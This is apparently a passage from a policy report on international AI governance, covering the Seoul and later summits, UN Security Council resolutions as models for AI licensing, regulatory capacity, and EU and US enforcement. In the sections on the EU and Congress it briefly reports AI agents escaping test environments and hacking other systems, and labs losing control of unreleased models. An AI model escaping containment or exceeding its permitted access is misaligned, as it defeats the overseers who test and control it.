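Some of the weaknesses conflict with the Seoul text. The companies had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The companies had also promised to explain any changes to their frameworks, but some made revisions that appeared to weaken them, without a clear justification.

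A draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's company, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework called for.

Several companies measured the risk of their own models against what competitors had released. Under such a rule, one careless release makes the next one look safer, so standards can fall throughout the industry without anyone openly breaking a promise. This is the competitive pressure we would expect from the Institute's argument.

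Stelling and colleagues judged frontier AI, a young industry, by criteria that describe what mature industries do. They assessed documents rather than conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score better than a careful one that published little. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other rankings put the companies in a different order, but the Midas Project also thought the thresholds were vague and gave no company more than a B−, so the general finding does not depend on one group's method.

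The promise not to release a model that is too dangerous is the hardest to check, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept it unless the company has clearly stated what would count as too dangerous. The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed, on the last day at Seoul, to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons. But the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined late in 2025 still used thresholds that each company had set for itself.

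### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

Governments met again in Paris in February 2025 for the third summit, called the "AI Action Summit". China signed the final statement, although it had stayed out of the Seoul Declaration. The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit. Axios (2025) reported that the American Vice President, JD Vance, told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

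New Delhi held the "AI Impact Summit" a year later. The Daily Tribune (2026) quotes the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, calling the change of name from "safety" to "impact" a positive development. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) also describes a shift away from safety and towards spreading AI and using it for economic development. This was a reasonable priority for many poorer countries, because getting access to AI was a more immediate problem for them than controlling its development.

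The New Delhi Declaration attracted far more support than Bletchley's. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it when it appeared. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian government information site, gives a later total of 91. But Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. According to TIME, the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting.

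The United States signed the New Delhi text, and Brookings inferred that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions for governing AI. The text was what Downs and colleagues called a shallow agreement, one that requires states to do little they would not have done anyway. That made it easy to sign and almost impossible to break.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) lists the summit's themes as trustworthy, inclusive and human-centred AI. The series still has no permanent staff, and each host provides its own. Belfield has suggested a standing secretariat, whose tasks could include following up with companies on the commitments they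 made at Seoul. Nobody has that job now, so charities and researchers have been doing the checking.

### Whether Bletchley began a process

The summit was easy to dismiss as empty because it created no obligations. British officials could respond by citing the chair's summary, which says that the ambitions of Bletchley "cannot be rooted in a single moment". On this view, getting rivals into the same room and arranging another meeting mattered more than writing rules on the first attempt. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, treats it as undisputed that the summit began a process of building consensus.

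The table lists the main promises made at Bletchley and Seoul and their status as of December 2026.

| Promise | Who made it | Legal force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks | Bletchley governments | None | Kept. Full reports came out in 2025 and 2026, the second without American backing |
| Build "respective risk-based policies" | Each Bletchley government | None | Hard to break, because each government decides what is appropriate |
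| Support an international research network | Bletchley governments | None | Kept by a smaller group of nine countries and the EU |
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley governments | None | Kept. Three summits followed, and a fourth is due in 2027 |
| Test new models before and after release | Ten countries and the EU, with ten companies | None | Partly kept, after a slow start |
| Publish a safety framework | 20 companies | None when made | 12 companies had done so by late 2025 |
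| Withhold a model if its risks stay above the company's thresholds | The same 20 companies | None when made | Outsiders cannot tell, because many thresholds are vague |
| Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 nations | None | Companies still set their own in late 2025 |

Governments did best at producing knowledge and holding meetings. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits Bletchley with the international scientific report and new government bodies for testing AI. These were real achievements, so it is wrong to call the summit empty. But Britain had its Taskforce before the summit and might have turned it into an institute anyway. The scientific report owes more to Bletchley because it depended on many governments agreeing to take part.

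The summits made less progress on the ideas that participants had put off in 2023. If they were working towards rules, each summit's commitments should have been a little stricter than the last. This happened at Seoul, which added risk thresholds and a promise to withhold dangerous models, but later summits had more members and weaker commitments. The sulphur agreements of the 1980s also began with modest promises, but their members later accepted stricter ones.

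Some of this was outside the organisers' control. Americans elected a new president between the Seoul and Paris summits, and even a treaty might not have survived that change. But it also shows the risk of putting off difficult decisions to a later meeting, because governments may want something else by then.

The idea that voluntary commitments should have "a legal or regulatory footing" made progress outside the summits. Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that now refer to safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

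Supporters of the summits can fairly say that the Seoul commitments helped here, because lawmakers could build on documents that companies had already agreed to write. The Institute could answer that companies had no duty to write or follow these documents until a legislature acted, and that both laws cover only some companies.

The California rule also shows that turning a promise into law does not by itself make it strong. The developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain €50 million by skipping a safety test, would have to commit dozens of violations before fines of $1 million each outweighed the gain, even if the authorities caught every one. And since the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The EU's approach is less vulnerable to this problem because public authorities help decide what the framework must contain.

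## What the UN Security Council can require of national governments

The UN Security Council can order governments to write rules for AI developers, whereas the AI summits could only ask them to. It ordered every country to pass laws against terrorism in 2001 and against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004. It has issued no similar order on AI, and none of its 15 members proposed one when they first debated the subject on 18 July 2023.

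### What governments wanted in July 2023

Guterres had the most ambitious plans. He suggested the UN's climate science panel and its nuclear and aviation agencies as models for the new UN body on AI. According to the record of the Security Council meeting, he thought governments had a "huge skills gap" in AI, which the new body could help to fill by gathering experts. He also recommended that each country write a strategy for the responsible design, development and use of AI. A strategy is weaker than national regulation, because a government can publish one without placing a duty on any company.

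James Cleverly, speaking for Britain, offered four principles: AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He listed international bodies already working on AI and said the autumn summit would consider how "coordinated action" could reduce the risks. He added that AI companies would "need to work with us". He did not mention national laws, in Britain or elsewhere.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN. He wanted ethical norms, laws and regulations to develop gradually, with each country free to build a system that suited its own conditions. He also wanted people to be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments. He accused some developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to obstruct other countries' technology.

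Russia doubted that the Security Council should be discussing AI. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, expected experts to take years to identify the risks. He opposed "supranational oversight bodies" for AI and any attempt by one country to impose its rules on others. But he also complained that governments had consistently lagged behind technology companies, and said that states should take the lead in regulating AI. The Russian example he gave was a nonbinding code of ethics written by the country's largest technology companies.

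Brazil thought it was too early to treat AI, a mainly civilian technology, as a security problem, and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. Ghana also wanted the wider membership to develop the principles, because it thought all countries had an equal stake in them.

Several smaller countries called for laws on AI. Gabon wanted the UN to encourage states to adopt national regulatory policies and to develop an international framework with proper controls. Ecuador called for a binding international framework because it considered ethical principles "indispensable but not sufficient". Mozambique wanted legislation on privacy and data security, and also a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence. Gabon and Mozambique were closer than the British government to the Ada Lovelace Institute's position on the need for national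 rules, though neither country had a frontier developer to regulate.

Yi Zeng, one of the invited experts, suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI. The meeting ended after about two hours without any decisions.

### Debates, statements and binding orders

The Council's meetings can end in several ways, with different legal consequences. The table also includes the General Assembly, which Brazil and Ghana preferred.

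| Outcome | Who has to agree | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| Council debate | Nobody | None, though the UN publishes what each country said |
| Council presidential statement | All 15 members | No legal duty, but it records a common position |
| Council resolution that only urges or recommends | At least nine members, with no permanent member against | Political pressure |
| Council resolution with binding decisions under Chapter VII | At least nine members, with no permanent member against | Every UN member has a legal duty to carry out the decisions |
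| General Assembly resolution | A majority of countries voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Usually a recommendation |

The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can veto a resolution by voting against it.

Before the Security Council can use Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, it must decide under Article 39 that peace is in danger or already broken, or that a state has committed aggression. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report, describes this as more a political judgement than a strictly legal one. The Council has treated problems well beyond armed conflict, such as epidemics, as threats. The Charter is not limited to particular technologies, so the Council could find that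 some uses of AI threaten the peace. But a permanent member can block that finding if it thinks, as Russia did in 2023, that nobody has shown a real connection between AI and peace.

Once the Council has found a threat, it can order states to take measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications with a country. It can also order states to change their own laws.

### The orders of 2001 and 2004

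The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and refuse them safe haven, and it set up a committee to receive reports on what each state had done. Earlier binding decisions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but this one applied to all states and had no end date.

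Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted in February that he had supplied nuclear technology to other countries through a network of private dealers. The main weapons treaties put duties on governments, and the Council wanted governments to control private individuals and groups as well. All 15 members voted in favour (UN Security Council, 2004).

The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) requires every state to:

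- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons, and from helping or paying others to do so
- account for dangerous materials, and protect them physically
- police its borders against smuggling
- control exports, with criminal or civil penalties for people who break the rules

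A "non-state actor" is any person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so the term covers companies and universities as well as terrorists. The Council told governments to regulate these actors rather than doing so itself. Even the UN's strongest legal instrument depends on national law to regulate companies, as we would expect from the Institute's argument about international agreements.

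In 2006 the British government carried out resolution 1373 by making an order that froze the assets of suspected terrorists. It relied on a general power in the United Nations Act 1946 instead of asking Parliament for a new statute. The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2010, ruling that such a serious interference with people's rights needed clearer authority from Parliament. Britain still had the same duty to the UN, but the government could not enforce the freezes against individuals until Parliament passed a new law, which it did within weeks.

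Resolution 1540 is binding only where the Council "decides" that states "shall" do something. Elsewhere the Council "calls upon" states to act, for instance by drawing up lists of the goods they control, and "invites" richer states to help those without the necessary laws, experience or money.

### Twenty years of checking

A committee of all the Council's members tracks how countries carry out resolution 1540. States send it reports, and a small group of experts helps it record each country's measures in a standard table. The Council originally gave the committee two years and has since extended its mandate until November 2032.

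By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported at least once, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). The resolution had called for first reports within six months, so the other eight were 21 years late. Only 39 states had submitted a voluntary plan for implementing the resolution.

The 96% reporting rate may overstate what governments have done, because a report may describe steps that a government only intends to take. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, says that six of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had enacted national export control laws. Export controls have been compulsory since 2004, though the other five members may restrict some exports through customs rules.

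Lack of means explains some of the gap. When the Council reviewed the committee's work in March 2026, several members pointed to uneven capacity and limited access to technical help, especially in developing countries. The committee tries to match states that need assistance with those that offer it. United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, a summary of an August 2025 meeting, mentions 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. The committee listed 46 states as offering help, so a shortage of donors does not seem to be the main obstacle.

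Politics has also slowed the work. In the UK government's *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* (2025), British diplomats complained that some committee members had blocked its experts from attending events on implementation. The following March, the United States had to present the committee's annual briefing because the Council had not yet appointed a chair for the year. Members also wanted to fill vacancies in the group of experts.

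The committee cannot fine anyone. The Council could impose sanctions on a state that ignored resolution 1540, but this would require another vote, which a permanent member could veto. These records show that the Council can get nearly every government to report but has much more trouble getting them all to legislate. They do not show how many of the laws exist because of the resolution, or whether those laws have kept a weapon out of a terrorist's hands.

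### Whether the Council was making law for the world

States can normally refuse an international obligation by staying out of the treaty, as Britain did with the 1985 sulphur protocol. But through Resolution 1540, the Security Council's 15 members required all 191 countries then in the UN to legislate. The five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto any resolution that would impose such a duty on them.

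The resolution "was not easily adopted", according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Six days before the vote, the Council held an open debate where non-members could speak. India, then a non-member, objected that the Council was taking on a legislative role that would upset its balance with the General Assembly.

Supporters could reply that a treaty would have taken years and that the countries with the weakest controls could have refused to join. A smuggler needs only one country without an export law. This is a good argument for a universal rule, but a weaker one for letting the Security Council's 15 members write it. The argument for a universal rule also applies to AI developers that might move abroad to escape regulation.

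The Council made some concessions to its critics by leaving existing treaties unchanged and letting states legislate "in accordance with their national procedures". It also required "appropriate effective" laws without defining either word. This flexibility made the resolution easier to accept, but made it harder to tell when a country had broken it.

### A resolution 1540 for AI

If the Council ordered every state to license the training of the most capable AI models, each state would have to pass a law requiring a licence from a national authority to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The authority would need power to inspect data centres, refuse licences and punish companies that trained without one. States would report to a committee within six months.

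In a country with several large developers, one company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the new law, it must first apply for a licence, describe its security and testing plans, and wait for a decision. If the authority thinks thieves could easily copy the model, it can refuse the licence until the company improves its protection. The committee in New York would see the statute and perhaps the number of licences, but would find it much harder to see whether the authority ever refused one. A government that feared falling behind a rival could approve every application after a day's paperwork and report full compliance. To prevent this, the Council would have to set minimum conditions for a licence, which would make the resolution harder to agree.

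A second country has a skilled testing institute but no law on frontier AI. The institute could advise on licence applications, but parliament would have to give someone the legal power to refuse them. The Security Council's order might make a large difference here, because ministers could tell reluctant legislators that the country had a duty to act. A working team of testers would also be ready to help. But a training licence would cover only models trained in that country. For models trained abroad, the institute would still depend on the consent of the developer or the help of its government.

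A third country, with no frontier developers and no institute, could comply with a very short law banning all training above the threshold. It would not need specialists to judge models, though officials would still have to notice a large data centre and find out what it was doing. At first the ban would change nothing, because nobody was planning to train such a model there. Its value would be in stopping a developer from moving there to avoid another country's rules. If a foreign company later offered to build a huge data centre, the government would have to choose between turning away the investment and creating a real licensing authority. It could ask other states for help, as countries do under resolution 1540.

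Most countries would resemble the third one. The order would require little of them and would heavily burden only a few states, several of which can veto it.

### The veto

Most of the significant AI systems counted in 2022 came from the United States, Britain and China, which are all permanent members of the Council and can veto its resolutions. A licensing order would therefore need the consent of the governments whose companies it would restrict most.

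The American position had hardened by September 2025. At a Council debate that month, the American representative said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. A resolution modelled on 1540 would not quite impose centralized control, because national authorities would issue the licences, and it might suit Russia's stated preference for regulation by states. But both countries could see the reporting committee as the beginning of international oversight, and the United States would also take on a duty to regulate an industry that it wanted to lead the world.

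The resolutions of 2001 and 2004 were easier in this respect because they targeted terrorists and smugglers, whom no permanent member openly wished to protect.

The Council might have a better chance with a narrower order requiring states to make it a crime to use AI to help build a biological weapon. Resolution 1540 already covers much of this, because it requires states to prohibit anyone from assisting a non-state actor that tries to acquire one. Such laws would apply to a person who knowingly used a model to help a terrorist, but probably not to a developer whose model helped a stranger without the company's knowledge, which is the case that testing and licensing are meant to prevent.

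Even on terrorism, the Council now has difficulty agreeing about technology. In September 2026 it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that talks were tense over naming particular groups and new wording on technology, even though the statement would not be binding.

### The problem of definition

Resolution 1540 could rely on existing lists to define "related materials", which are items that could be used for weapons and are covered by existing treaties and arrangements or national control lists. Chemists and nuclear engineers had spent decades writing such lists. By contrast, even the term AI has no universally agreed definition, as Security Council Report points out.

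A threshold based on computing is measurable but can quickly become outdated. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth as many, to match a model that once needed 10²⁶, and would no longer need a licence. The Council could lower the threshold, but each change would need a new vote. Letting countries adjust it themselves would be quicker, but developers could then look for the country with the highest threshold.

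The Council could instead define the models by what they can do, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. This definition would stay relevant as training became more efficient. But the licence has to come before training, when there is no model to test. An authority would have to predict the model's abilities from its size and design, or license its release instead of its training. Both options would depend on reliable evaluations, which Jack Clark told the Council were missing.

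A Council order to license "dangerous AI" without defining the term could give a government an excuse to control any software it disliked. Resolution 1373 similarly left terrorism undefined, so each government applied its own definition, and some could use the Council's order to justify prosecuting their opponents.

### The UN's record since 2023

The Council has returned to AI several times without creating any duties. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a second formal meeting, which the United States convened in December 2024, and informal meetings on disinformation and on safe AI. In October 2024 the Council adopted a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, committing itself to consider scientific advances more systematically. Supporters then tried and failed to get regular analysis from the Secretary-General to put this into practice.

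At the September 2025 debate, Panama asked for an international regulatory framework, and Poland's president thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict. The American rejection came at the same meeting. On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* explains that the four members avoided taking a position on how to govern AI because states disagree about whether the Council should have a role. Their statement also had less weight than a presidential statement because the other 11 Council members had not joined it.

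In March 2026, Security Council Report described the Council's work on new technology as "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". It recommended an informal group of experts, similar to what Yi Zeng had suggested almost three years earlier.

The General Assembly has set up more institutions for AI than the Security Council has, as Brazil and Ghana had hoped. In September 2024, UN members decided to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel on AI that Bengio now co-chairs. A resolution of August 2025 set the terms for both. The panel's members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They report every year to the dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York.

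The panel can give small countries the same summary of the evidence that large ones have, which is useful to governments with few specialists. But it cannot make developers hand over test results, so it will know less about unreleased models than the companies do. The dialogue lets every country state its views, including the many that were never invited to Bletchley Park, but it cannot order countries to legislate, and a country can take part without changing its own laws or policies.

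Guterres wanted governments to use both for more than discussion. He told the Council on 24 November 2026 that they should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate its risks, and a framework for managing those risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account". In aviation, national authorities do most of this. In 2023 he had wanted governments to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but he was still asking them to begin negotiating it.

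In late November 2026, one of the UN General Assembly's main committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia drafted the text, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). The draft called for developing countries to have better access to AI, opposed letting a few states or companies keep the technology to themselves, and left out military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. If adopted, the resolution would not require any government to pass a law.

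## What a state needs in order to regulate AI developers

A government that signs a treaty on AI, or receives an order from the Security Council, needs a domestic body that can carry it out. That body needs regulatory capacity, meaning the legal powers, access to information, technical staff, money and independence to make rules for developers and enforce them.

A regulator can have four of these and still fail because it lacks the fifth. Suppose a law forbids companies from releasing any model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A developer hurriedly tests a new model that does give such help, and releases it even though its own scientists warn that the test was inadequate.

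### How enforcement fails when one part is missing

If the regulator lacks only legal powers, its experts can confirm the scientists' warning with their own tests and ask the developer to withdraw the model, but the developer can refuse. A prohibition achieves little unless the law also lets somebody order a withdrawal, impose a fine or go to court.

A regulator with no right to information can test the released model as any customer could, but it will not see the scientists' warning. It may never hear of a model that the developer uses only internally. On 16 September 2026, the American campaign group ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups described the companies' recent voluntary disclosures as progress, but said they covered only what the companies chose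 to share.

A regulator without technical staff cannot tell when a developer's results come from a poor test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed "gate" that frontier models would have to pass in the United States. The gate would constrain developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, had enough people and tools to keep pace with every release. If five developers each release a major model every three months, and one team of assessors needs a month per model, the team can assess only 12 of the 20 models released in a year. The agency must either delay the other eight or let them through unexamined.

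Even a regulator with excellent staff can run short of money, because it also has to pay for computing power to run tests and for court cases over contested fines, which can last years. If its budget covers one such case at a time and each takes three years, other developers have little to fear until the case ends.

The last part, independence, means the regulator can act against a company even when the company or a minister would prefer it did not. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that the British government replaced the head of the Competition and Markets Authority in January 2025 because it thought the authority's plans to promote growth were insufficient. Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities, and this dispute was not about AI safety. But an official who remembered it might hesitate to block a model whose developer had just promised to build a data centre.

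A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the weakest part matters most. If each part is a separate hurdle, the chance that a serious violation ends in a penalty is the product of the chances of clearing each one.

| Chance of clearing each hurdle | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|
| All five at 90% | 59% |
| Four at 90%, one at 10% | 6.6% |
| The same, but one of the strong parts improves to 100% | 7.3% |
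| The same, but the weak part improves to 20% | 13.1% |

A government that hires more scientists for a regulator with hardly any legal powers is in the third row. In practice the hurdles are less separate, because good staff can sometimes work out what a company is hiding, and some companies cooperate without being forced to. Still, a missing part lowers the chance of a penalty, which is *p* in the deterrence sum, and so raises the fine needed to make a company obey.

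### Coverage, capability and urgency

The Ada Lovelace Institute judged the British white paper of 2023 by three tests, and sorted its 18 recommendations under them.

Coverage means that safeguards extend to every part of the economy where people use AI. The Institute found gaps in recruitment, which no regulator monitors comprehensively, and in education and policing, where oversight is uneven. Regulators often do not directly oversee the work of central government departments, such as administering benefits or detecting tax fraud. To fill these gaps, the Institute suggested a "backstop" regulator for fields that had none, and an AI ombudsman to help people with complaints. Regulators could also have learned from those complaints where harm was occurring.

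Capability is closest to regulatory capacity as defined here. The Institute wanted the government to consider giving all regulators a common set of AI powers. With these powers, regulators could demand information from companies that develop, sell or use AI, make those companies publish it where appropriate, and set safety requirements for developers before a product reached the market.

The Institute also saw a weakness in the government's plan to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to its five principles. A regulator could meet this duty by mentioning the principles in a strategy document. The Institute therefore proposed that regulators report to Parliament against set performance measures, and that ministers respond formally when somebody identified a risk that existing rules did not control.

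The Institute compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail, where regulation costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and expected AI regulation to need funding on a similar scale. Some of the money would go to the Information Commissioner's Office and to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law. The Institute also objected to a data protection bill that would have limited the Information Commissioner's freedom to issue guidance without the government's agreement, although independence was not one of the three tests.

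Harm could spread before the government acted. Ministers expected to take at least a year to put the first version of their framework into practice, while companies were already building foundation models into everyday products. The Institute proposed requiring developers to report on their training runs, their internal audits, the data used to train a model and the other companies involved in supplying it. It wanted this duty to apply to every powerful foundation model available in Britain, rather than only "frontier" models, because "frontier" is hard to define and its meaning changes over time.

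The Institute would have accepted voluntary reporting as a first step. Even that would have made the government less reliant on industry experts to explain what industry was doing.

In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government for a gap analysis of the existing regulators. It would examine whether each had enough resources and expertise, and whether any needed new powers to enforce the white paper's principles. The analysis was sensible because different gaps need different remedies. The Treasury can pay for specialists without a new law, but only Parliament can give a regulator new powers. In 2022 researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, had already found that regulators lacked AI expertise, coordinated poorly and had limited resources.

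### A tester without powers

An AI safety institute and a regulator may employ similar people and run the same tests. If a developer disagrees with them, the institute can publish its findings or advise ministers, but the regulator can order the developer to act.

Britain's institute is the strongest evidence against the view that only a regulator can achieve much. Its predecessor, the Taskforce, received an initial £100 million, far more than the European Union or the United States gave their equivalents, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The institute recruited well from the leading AI companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one moved as quickly as a technology start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it had access to a model. His praise carries less weight because Anthropic had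 chosen to give the institute access and the institute could not punish it, although a company with something to hide would have preferred a slower tester.

The institute had money and staff, and as part of a government department it did not depend on developers for income, but it had no power to demand access. The hurdle model would predict the delays in pre-release access reported in 2024.

But the institute later studied many frontier systems, still with developers' consent, so lacking the power to compel access did not stop its work. In return for access, developers get benefits such as free work by specialists and a chance to fix faults before criminals find them. These benefits are largest when the developer wants to know the answer, and much smaller when a bad result might delay a valuable product. We can't tell how often this happens from the number of systems tested, because that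 count leaves out any model that a developer withheld and any test that the institute wanted to run but could not.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, perhaps to match the language of the new American administration, but did not change its basic aims. At the end of 2026 it was still publishing some of the best evidence on frontier models but had no legal power over the companies that made them. Britain had also put most of its new money into the AI Security Institute, while the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the regulators that could enforce data protection and equality law needed more.

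One remedy would be to turn the institute into the regulator. It already has the expertise, which a government cannot create by passing a law. Opponents reply that developers talk more freely to scientists who cannot fine them, and that the institute would lose this cooperation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* adds that this objection might be stronger if the Trump administration saw British rules for American models as overreach. It recommends a British regulator that has expertise and enforcement powers and can adapt its rules as the technology changes.

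A state can separate the right to investigate from the power to punish, as Britain does in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The investigators do not assign blame, which encourages pilots and engineers to speak openly. But the law requires airlines to report accidents and gives investigators the right to examine the wreckage. An AI institute could similarly have a legal right to test models without the power to fine their developers. It would need a separate regulator to act on the results.

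### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has the powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

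The AI Act's sequence of enforcement steps matters as much as the size of the fine. The Commission can first ask a provider for documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading information, even if the model turns out to be safe. A developer that delayed the British institute's access in 2024 faced no such penalty.

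The first test of these powers may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

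Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could have full powers and still be unable to use them on one of the year's most alarming failures, because the agents escaped during tests and not in a product on sale. The Commission could answer that both companies sell models in Europe, and that the incidents are evidence of how they manage the risks of those models. The courts may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

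The case will also test the other parts of regulatory capacity. Regulators learned of the escapes from the companies' disclosures, so they still need a way to detect incidents that a company does not disclose. Commission staff will have to judge technical evidence from two firms that know their systems much better than any outsider does. The Commission may also find it hard to stay independent. It negotiates trade for the EU, including with the United States, where both companies are based, and it may come under pressure to use the investigations as a bargaining chip.

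### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has jurisdiction over the most important AI developers but no federal statute written for them. Without one, the White House has acted on its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group known as the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration as already operating something close to a pre-release approval system. A later president could abandon such arrangements, as Trump abandoned Biden's reporting rule.

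At the start of December, members of Congress had three main proposals for a more lasting system, none of which is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
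| Who tests the models | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | A developer needs approval to release an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Republican sponsor | One | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act would give a regulator the most capacity. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover some activity that the EU's research exemption may leave out. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing a limit on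 capabilities would require very good measurement, and monitoring was becoming harder in 2026.

The sponsors had published an outline of the bill on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments. The bill would add civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

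Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The Commerce Secretary would have the emergency power to stop a dangerous model almost immediately, but if the evaluators were among the delayed measures, the Secretary would lack the people best placed to identify such a model during those 18 months. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute considered a one-year wait too long. However, a regulator that began work before hiring anyone would have to take companies' word for most things.

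Whether government or private organisations test AI models affects staffing and independence. Private organisations can pay higher salaries and expand quickly as the number of models grows. But few exist, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that the young market for AI assurance could become a "point of failure" if policymakers expected too much of it. An auditor may also be reluctant to offend a developer that chooses and pays it. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent. That argument will weaken if many more companies reach the frontier.

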